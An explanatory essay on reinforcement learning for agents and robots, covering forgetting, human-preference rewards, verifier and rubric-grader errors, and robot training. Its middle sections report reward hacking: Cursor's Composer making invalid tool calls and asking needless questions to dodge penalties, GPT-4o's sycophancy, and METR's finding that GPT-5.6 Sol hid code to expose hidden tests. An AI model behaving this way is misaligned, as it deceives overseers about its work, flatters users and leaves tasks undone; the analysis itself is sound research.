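If the company needs its agent to handle purchase orders after release, it could continue training the same model on purchase orders alone. This risks catastrophic forgetting, and how much the agent forgets depends partly on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning that had learned the new task equally well.

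Their explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions, and that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy from its old behaviour on that task, measured by KL divergence. Suppose the agent already uses method A in 10% of its attempts and method B in 0.1%, and both work. Always using A gives a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.3, from the old policy, while always using B gives 6.9. If an expert's demonstrations happen to use B, fine-tuning on them trains the agent to always use B. Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own attempts, where successes with A are a hundred times as common, so it tends to reach A, the solution closer to the old policy.

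On-policy distillation has some of the same advantage because the student also learns from its own attempts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it changed the weights about 55% as much as reinforcement learning did and caused less forgetting. But neither method prevents forgetting. Their specialists had learned entirely by reinforcement learning and still lost those 11.4 points on the harder tests.

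Mixing earlier kinds of tasks into the new training helps here too. Wang and colleagues added coding prompts to a student's mathematics training and used the original base model as the teacher for those prompts, which also trained the student to behave as it had before. Compared with ordinary distillation, this improved five of eight scores outside the training domain. The student's AIME 2025 score rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the base model's, while its score on the grade-school problems fell by only 0.2 points.

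The company could also keep its specialists, train a new one for purchase orders from the original base, and repeat the distillation. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures for the smaller model, an average specialist takes about 1,040 GPU-hours, so adding a domain this way would take about 1,790 GPU-hours, compared with 3,040 for repeating the whole mixed run. Distillation takes more GPU-hours at the start, but would take fewer in total by the third added domain. This estimate assumes that new domains need about as much compute as the old ones and that repeating the distillation doesn't take longer as the number of teachers grows.

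## Reward from people and from tests, and its errors

A company that trains a purchase-order specialist also needs a way to check whether a purchase order is right. In mathematics, DeepSeek could compare each answer with a known one. For much other work, only a person can check the result reliably, and nobody can watch millions of episodes. An agent rewarded by people therefore has to learn a lot from each judgement.

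### Learning from comparisons of short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to a backflip. The person could also call the two equal, or skip a pair that was impossible to compare. The researchers did not write a reward function for the backflip or provide a demonstration.

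These choices train a reward model, a network that gives a number to every moment of the robot's behaviour. Let R_A be the sum of those numbers over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The model's prediction is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With R_A = 2 and R_B = 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses B, training lowers R_A and raises R_B, with a larger correction when the wrong prediction was more confident. The researchers also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so one careless click has little effect on the model.

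The agent then learns from the reward model by an ordinary policy gradient method. The person answers 900 questions, but the network scores every moment of every episode. In the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The new reward is also dense, because a person can prefer a clip in which the robot leans back slightly further long before any clip shows a complete flip. In Enduro, a racing game in which random driving rarely overtakes anyone, people tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score.

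With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. An agent filing an expense claim would be even harder to judge, since two seconds of clicking show almost nothing about whether the amount is correct. The labour was still cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

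The reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what people have judged. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that none of the labelled clips showed, and the policy gradient pushes it towards those whose reward the model overestimates. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The normal procedure therefore collects comparisons throughout training, mostly of pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of human play, which are available before the first comparison.

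People can also teach an agent without judging its behavior. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an assistant alongside a second agent that was told which of two kinds of object to collect. The assistant had to infer the goal from its partner's movements. When a person later took the partner's place, they scored better with the assistant than alone. The person gave no rewards, but the assistant had already received many while training on the same small family of tasks.

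### Cursor's users as the source of reward

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors for most of their labels. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, gets its judgements from customers as they work. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example:

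- An accepted suggestion earns 0.75.
- A rejected suggestion earns −0.25.
- Showing nothing earns 0.

If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when p is above 25%. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

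Each suggestion is in effect an episode with one action, so it is clear which action earned the reward. But the policy gradient has to be computed from the current model's suggestions, so after every update Cursor has to release the new snapshot to its users to find out how they respond. In September 2025, releasing a snapshot and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming the same number of requests. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. So the model mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would reject, which is useful but different from learning to write better code.

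Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new snapshot for regressions and releases it. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest for so much data, and Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and requires large batches.

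They also found two cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In one case, Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Chang and colleagues also discarded attempts when training Rufus-Air, but only those in which the computer had failed. Such a filter is safe as long as the agent can't cause the failure itself.

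In the second case, Composer learned to hold back when in doubt, much as Cursor wanted Tab to do. That is fine for an autocomplete tool, but an agent that does it leaves the user's task unfinished. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. With the example rewards above, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average, while asking the user a question earns 0. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

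Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in real use, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but users sometimes like the behaviour and so have no reason to complain.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

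OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Training can make flattery more likely even if no one rewards it on purpose. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total and the primary reward for the rest, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.58. If ratings count for 50%, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more likely.

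OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and chose to trust the user data. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because the existing ones accurately recorded that users liked the answers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

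An office agent could have the same problem. The worker approves a claim that looks right, and the accounts department rejects it two weeks later. A reward based on her approval would teach the agent to produce claims that look right to her.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

When an agent writes software, a program can test its code, which seems to avoid the need for human judgement. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public Python projects. The agent reads a bug report and changes the code. It succeeds if the new code passes both the tests that the original code failed and the tests that check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests.

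OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a good solution with a different function name failed.
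- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so flawed problems were probably overrepresented among them. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after finding flaws in roughly 30% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

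These audits covered evaluations, so they don't measure how many training tasks have the same flaws, but developers also use similar tests as rewards. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the original tests passed. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention would usually fail every attempt in a group, which wastes computation but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Such a test does more damage if some attempts pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled in its reasoning a required parameter from the project's release notes. Used as a training reward, that test would favour remembering the project over solving the problem as described.

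Tests can also accept bad work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
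|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The first and last rows cover the same attempts, but their results differ by a factor of at least 24 because the results depend on the verifier. METR didn't study how the model came to cheat, and it says the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often it cheats, so the evaluation doesn't prove that faulty rewards in training were the cause. But if a training environment had the same weaknesses and checked only whether the tests passed, the cheating attempts would earn full reward and become more likely.

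### Errors that an agent can exploit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found that the kind of error usually matters more than its frequency. Let FP be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and FN the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

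1 − FN − FP

If a test gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, right answers earn 1 − FN on average and wrong answers earn FP, where FN is the fraction of right answers rejected and FP is the fraction of wrong answers accepted. With FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.1, the difference is 0.7. Subtracting the group's average reward removes what right and wrong answers earn in common, so the agent still learns in the right direction, at roughly 70% of the normal rate. If the difference is 0, the agent learns nothing, and if it is negative, the agent learns to prefer wrong answers.

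Some models learn well despite frequent random errors in the reward. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the trainer reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the trainer reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the formula gives 0.4 and so predicts only slower learning.

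Random errors are also more harmful when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts and the verifier has the error rates above. In 1,000 attempts, about 8 of the 10 successes and 99 of the 990 failures earn a reward, so more than 90% of rewards go to failures. The rewarded failures have little in common, so their effects should cancel eventually, but this takes many more episodes.

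An error that the agent can learn to trigger is worse than a random one because its effects don't cancel. If the agent finds the exploit by chance, reinforcement learning strengthens it as it would a good solution. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage. The loss depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training.

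This explains why a low error rate measured before training can be misleading, and why some large errors are harmless. In one programming study, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without teaching the model bad habits, and its performance on held-out problems changed by only 0.20.

Checkers that follow fixed rules mostly make the safer mistake of rejecting correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula, the rule-based checker keeps about 90% of the learning signal and the language model keeps about 50%. But fixed rules work only when there is a known answer to compare with.

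### Graders for work that no test can check

Developers often use a language model to grade answers such as medical explanations or travel plans against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. GitHub does something similar to train the model that suggests edits in Copilot. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion against specific criteria, which GitHub updates as it finds new strengths and weaknesses in the suggestions.

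Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is negative for a fault, and the grader sets g_k to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

Suppose a note attached to an expense claim should explain the purpose of the trip (weight 3) and name the relevant policy (weight 2), and must not invent a receipt (weight −5). A note that explains the trip, omits the policy and invents no receipt scores (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. An empty note scores 0.5 for not inventing a receipt, so even the choice of weights can create a loophole.

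To measure grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders' judgements with the majority vote of three stronger models, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table gives errors as a percentage of all the judgements each grader made.

| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
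| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 updates, they checked the criteria for which the model had newly received credit. In medicine, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The reward kept rising, but much of the rise came from credit that GPT-4o-mini gave in error. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

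Weak and strong graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, only hinted at what was required, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. For example, a grader checking whether an expense note explains why the train wasn't an option might give credit just because the note mentions a taxi.

Developers can't easily remove these errors by asking several models and taking a vote. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested frontier models on rubrics for research and coding agents and found substantial noise. Majority voting helped, but each additional vote helped less. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models counted for only about as much as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing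 the grader produced a different trained policy even with the same rubric.

The model being trained can also provide a warning sign, without scores from stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues had it write answers while seeing the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. If training works, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together, because the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. The probabilities kept converging to the end of training with the strong grader but stopped partway through with the weak one. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 updates of the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked, so a developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

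Running a grader can cost very little, about $12 for 50 training steps in a small example in *Autorubric* (2026). But the example used roughly 3,000 criteria that experts had selected, about seven for each of its 402 prompts. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined.

Some work is also hard to divide into criteria. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a grader that first decides how to judge the response to each request. It checks a travel plan against separate requirements such as budget and schedule, but judges a story as a whole. Their full method, which also protects skills from earlier training, beat the strongest alternative by about one point on average.

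Even an accurate grader can only apply the rubric it receives. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for including something. The trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

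## Robots and one policy rewarded on many physical tasks

Much of the work that people would like to hand over is physical, such as folding laundry or packing boxes. A robot can learn it from the same occasional reward as an office agent, but practice is harder to arrange:

- Episodes run in real time, because nobody can make a cup fall faster.
- After each attempt, someone or something has to put the scene back as it was.
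- No database records whether a shirt is folded, so a camera or a person has to judge.
- Failed exploration breaks things. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, point out that a single crash often destroys a racing drone.

Ten robots running day and night produce 14,400 episodes a day if each episode takes one minute, including the reset. At that rate, the 5.3 million attempts that trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero would take a year. A hundred tasks would each get 144 episodes a day, so a task with a 1% success rate would yield one or two successes a day. Simulation is far faster. Ten robots that each choose 50 actions a second perform about 43 million actions a day, while Green and colleagues simulated 500 million steps of drone flight in two hours on one graphics processor.

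### MT-Opt and its seven robots

QT-Opt, an earlier system from Google's robotics researchers, took more than 500,000 attempts to learn a single skill, grasping objects from a bin, which is about five weeks of the budget above. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) tried to spread the practice across 12 tasks by training one network on all of them with seven robots. One task was to lift any object, seven were to lift a particular one, such as a plastic carrot, and four were to place an object on a plate.

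A second neural network took the last camera image of each episode as input and returned a reward of 0 or 1 for each task. To train it, a user showed the camera examples of success and of near misses, such as an object beside the plate instead of on it. The user filmed these in pairs so that the network couldn't rely on irrelevant clues such as the user's hands. As the robots practised, they reached situations that the network misclassified, so the researchers kept labelling images. They eventually labelled about 5,000 per task, which is nearly three hours of work at two seconds an image.

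Resets were fairly easy because the objects lay in bins. The robots could also do one task after another, since lifting an object leaves it ready to be placed.

The policy learned by Q-learning. A network Q(s, a, i) predicts the return on task i if the robot sees image s and takes action a. Training moves this prediction towards

r_i + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, i)

where r_i is the reward for task i, s′ is the next image, and γ is the discount factor. The target needs only a record of what happened, whichever policy chose the action. The robots can therefore learn from old episodes, while GRPO needs fresh attempts from a recent version of the policy.

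Like the agent in *Unicorn*, robots can also learn a task from episodes recorded for other tasks. Kalashnikov and colleagues used the success detector to grade the same final image for several tasks, which they call task impersonation. They compared three rules for deciding which tasks an episode should be used to train. They also tested balancing each training batch so that every task had an equal share and the ratio of successes to failures was fixed.

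| Tasks that learn from an episode | Average success, unbalanced | Average success, balanced | Six tasks with least data, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 32% | 55% | 42% |
| All tasks | 21% | 35% | 21% |
| Tasks that use the same skill | 46% | 58% | 50% |

Sharing data across all tasks hurt performance because it swamped each task with irrelevant failures. A robot learns little about lifting a bottle from attempts to place a carrot on a plate. Sharing data within a skill helped most on tasks with little data. For the average task, balancing the data mattered more, and once it was balanced, sharing added only 3 points.

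The failures were valuable. The robots had tried to lift a sausage 5,400 times, with 800 successes. Their attempts to lift any object supplied another 11,200 successes and as many as 740,000 failures. A policy trained only to lift sausages, using all the successes but just the 4,600 original failures, succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy, which also learned from the other failures, succeeded 39% of the time. Many of those failures were good grasps of the wrong object, so the network learned from them what to avoid. But the two policies also differed in how many tasks they learned, so the additional failures may not explain the whole gain.

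Training on more tasks improved success rates even when the data stayed the same. The 12-task network succeeded in 89% of attempts at lifting any object and 85% of attempts at placing it, compared with 82% and 63% for a network trained on those two tasks alone.

The robots made 14,000 attempts in less than a day to add two new tasks, picking up a cloth and covering an object with it. Each robot averaged at most 43 seconds per attempt, so one minute is a realistic estimate for simple tasks. The extended network succeeded in 70% of attempts at picking up the cloth and 44% at covering the object, compared with 33% and 5% for a policy trained without the earlier data. After another 16,000 attempts, the extended network's success rates rose to 92% and 79%.

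MT-Opt is good evidence that one policy can learn several physical tasks from a sparse reward. But the tasks were closely related, and the researchers decided by hand which ones used the same skill. They also wrote crude scripts for picking and placing to get the first successes.

### Physical Intelligence and one label per episode

Newer robots get their first successes from pretraining, as language models do. The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started from such a model, pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and improved it through practice on real robots.

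A person labels each episode as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large additional penalty at the end of a failed episode, so a faster success earns a higher return. A value network V predicts the return, which for a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is then

A = (sum of the N rewards) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

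Suppose the network predicts 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, because the robot is now expected to finish 50 steps sooner than first predicted. If the robot instead drops the coffee filter during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 900, the advantage is −350. This calculation turns one label per episode into a score for each part of the episode.

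Policy gradients are hard to use with this kind of model, which produces a movement by gradually refining random noise. Amin and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is working, the model always receives "Advantage: positive". In some episodes an expert took control to correct a mistake, and the researchers marked all these corrections as positive. The model therefore learned from expert corrections as well as from reward, and the corrections helped with large errors and with exploration.

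In Physical Intelligence's tests, this training more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. However, practice is slower than in the simple budget. Assembling a box has a ten-minute limit, and if every attempt took that long, ten robots would make 1,440 attempts a day.

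Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model for each task. Their results therefore support the claim that real robots can learn from sparse rewards, but they don't show that one policy can learn the laundry, coffee and box tasks together.

### From one picking task to 144

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on many tasks at once and tested it on others. They started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and trained it to pick up household objects in simulated homes. Each task paired one object with one scene. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, and the largest used 12 objects, with 12 scenes for each object. The researchers chose tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded about 30% of the time, so the policy could earn rewards from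 the start of training.

In each round, the robot attempted every task 20 times and then learned from the results. The reward was −1 per step until it succeeded. Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of learning:

- In filtered fine-tuning, the policy imitates its own successful episodes.
- In Best-of-N, the policy stays as it was. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict the return of each possible movement. The policy proposes 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest.
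- In OGPO, the critic also trains the policy, which learns to propose movements with higher ratings.

All three methods improved the policy on its training tasks, and OGPO improved it most. After training on a single task, however, the policy often got worse at picking up other objects. With more training tasks, the two methods that use a critic also began to improve performance on unseen tasks. Gains over π0.5 reached 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for new objects, raising success rates from about 30% to roughly 88% and 68%. The result for new objects is the better measure of how gains grow with the number of tasks, because every policy was tested on the same six objects, whereas the set of new scenes changed with the training objects.

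The kind of variety mattered too. Training on one object in 16 scenes barely helped with new objects, while training on eight objects, each in one scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, but a new object may require a different grasp.

Success rates fell in some cases even though the average rose. After training on 144 tasks, OGPO succeeded on wine bottles 12% of the time, well below π0.5's rate. Best-of-N reached 44% on the same objects once the training set included similar shapes such as soap dispensers. Best-of-N can only choose among movements that π0.5 already proposes, so its gains come from using existing skills more reliably, much like the gains Yue and colleagues found in language models.

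Korniak and colleagues also tested filtered fine-tuning and Best-of-N on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that differ much more in their goals and movements. Training on up to 64 of these tasks did not improve performance on unseen ones. The positive result therefore applies to picking up new objects, but not to new kinds of tasks.

None of this took place on real robots. The largest run used 144 × 20 × 15 = 43,200 episodes, which would take ten robots three days at one minute per episode. Setting up 144 scenes and resetting each one 300 times would be harder. Best-of-N would also slow the robot down, since choosing among 32 movements takes about half a second on a powerful processor, 3.5 times as long as producing one. The researchers suggest choosing among eight on a real robot.

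A critic trained on 64 tasks gave the robot a better start on new tasks than a critic trained from scratch, but it lost that lead after one more round of practice and then fell behind. The researchers suspect a loss of plasticity.

### Ten objects and a robot hand

In *UniDex-ViTac*, Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) compared training directly on many tasks with training specialists first. Their robot has an arm and a four-fingered hand, and its only skill is to grasp an object, lift it 20 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. Each of the ten tasks uses a different object, such as a mug or a power drill. The reward is dense, with points for following a person's recorded movements and for touching the object.

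Each specialist practised with one object in 8,192 simultaneous simulations. It received information that a working robot wouldn't have, including the object's exact position, weight and friction, and the recording of a person lifting it. The specialists succeeded in 94.3% of tests. A single policy trained directly on all ten objects, with the same kinds of information and reward, had a final success rate of 56.0%.

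This 38-point gap measures fairly directly how much performance was lost by sharing one policy. The shared policy had 10,000 updates while each specialist had 1,000, so total practice was about equal. But its network was no larger than a specialist's, and Nauman and colleagues' results suggest that a larger one would have suffered less interference. The 56.0% is also the score at the end of training, while the specialists' figure comes from a separate test with 500 trials per object.

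Lee and colleagues then collected 10,000 successful episodes from the specialists and trained a generalist to imitate them. It reached 68.3% using only a depth camera, the positions of its own joints and fingertips, and four signals showing which fingertips are touching something. That was 12 points better than direct training, despite having less information, though the generalist also had a different network and learned by imitation. Unlike the student in DeepSeek-V4, it learned from its teachers' episodes and not its own.

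The generalist still scored 26 points below the specialists on average. That gap combines the effects of sharing one policy, learning by imitation, and losing the human recording and other privileged information. Not knowing the object's exact position probably isn't the main cause. An imitating policy given the object's identity and position instead of the camera's view scored only 58.4%, even with the touch signals. The gap also varied widely between objects, from 4 points for a bleach bottle to 47 for the mug.

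The generalist policy succeeded in 73 of 110 physical trials without any practice on a real robot. It succeeded in 42 of 60 trials with familiar objects and 31 of 50 with new ones, so most of the skill it learned in simulation carried over.

### A racing drone on unfamiliar tracks

Green and colleagues trained a single policy to race a drone through gates on tracks it had never seen. They trained it in 96 simulations at once, each with its own track, and gave it a dense reward for getting closer to the next gate. As in XLand, a program supplied the tasks and replaced those that were no longer useful. After each round of training, it replaced a track with probability

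p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

where ρ measures how steadily the reward on that track has been rising or falling, and 0 means no trend. With ρ = 0.1 the probability is 9%, and with ρ = 0.01 it is 91%. This rule improved the score on unseen tracks by about 10% compared with keeping the same tracks throughout, while replacing tracks at random slightly lowered it. The design of the tracks mattered more. Placing gates at random, instead of along a smooth curve that a drone can follow, halved the score.

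The generalist completed a lap without crashing in 69.8% of attempts on 40 unseen tracks, while agents trained on a single track never did. Those agents seemed to have memorised one flight path, and one of them crashed after the researchers added a gate along the route it already flew.

On four tracks designed by people, the generalist's speed was 14.5% lower than that of these specialists. Its lap times were 18% longer on average, ranging from 9% longer on one track to 37% longer on another.

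This gap can't be compared with the 26-point gap for the robot hand. Lap times cover only successful flights, while the hand's score is its success rate. The drone specialists had also trained on the tracks used in the comparison, whereas the generalist was flying them for the first time. The hand's generalist, by contrast, had learned from episodes with all ten test objects. The drone's gap therefore reflects the generalist's lack of practice on the track as well as any performance lost by sharing a network.

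Lack of practice may account for much of it. When Green and colleagues trained the generalist further on a single track, it needed on average 23% as many training iterations as a new specialist and ended up with faster laps. But this again produces a separate specialist for each track. A single specialist trained on the four tracks in turn could no longer complete a track once training had moved on to the next.

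## Copying and distributing a trained snapshot

Robots can take months to learn a skill, but another robot of the same design can use that skill as soon as it receives the snapshot. Developers also copy policies during training to gather experience, and they can start a new agent from an old snapshot.

### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot always contains the policy's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up a little over 60 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. That is enough to run the policy, but three other things may be missing:

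- The optimiser's state. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. With these and a more precise copy of the weights, the training state takes 12 bytes per weight, or about 380 gigabytes. A developer with only the smaller file can continue training but has to build up the averages again.
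- Stored episodes. Agents that learn by Q-learning, like MT-Opt's robots, keep reusing old episodes, so losing them is costly. GRPO needs fresh attempts anyway and loses little.
- The memory of a running agent. If someone copies only the weights while the agent is halfway through an expense claim, the copy can file claims but has no record of which receipts are already attached. Everything AdA works out about a new task is in this memory too.

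### INTELLECT-2 and its borrowed computers

Prime Intellect used the public internet to try an arrangement like IMPALA's, in which many copies of a policy send episodes to one learner. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Computers lent by outside contributors generated the answers, and a central cluster updated the weights.

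After each training step, the cluster cuts the new weights into pieces and sends them to relay servers. The contributors' machines start downloading before a relay has the whole file. Each machine then computes a checksum, a short number that depends on every byte, and compares it with the cluster's. If the two differ, the machine discards the file and waits for the next snapshot, because this one would probably be out of date by the time a second download finished.

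Sending 62 gigabytes to every machine took 14 minutes on average. In one of the two main runs, it then took about 22 minutes to collect and verify enough answers, and another 22 to train on them. Running these stages one after another would have taken about 58 minutes per step, so the copies of the model kept answering questions with old weights while new ones were being sent. This meant the cluster was rarely idle, but the answers came from weights two steps old, or about 16 updates behind, because each step consisted of eight updates.

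A stranger might also cheat, for example by running a smaller model or picking easy problems. The system chose the problems by a fixed formula and required a compact record of the model's internal activity with every answer. A trusted computer could check this record up to 100 times faster than the stranger's machine had generated the answer.

INTELLECT-2's training raised QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 AIME from 76.6% to 78.8% and on a programming test from 66.1% to 67.8%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 83.4% to 81.5%. Because the gains were so small, INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that scattered copies of a model can supply the data for a training run than that the run was worthwhile.

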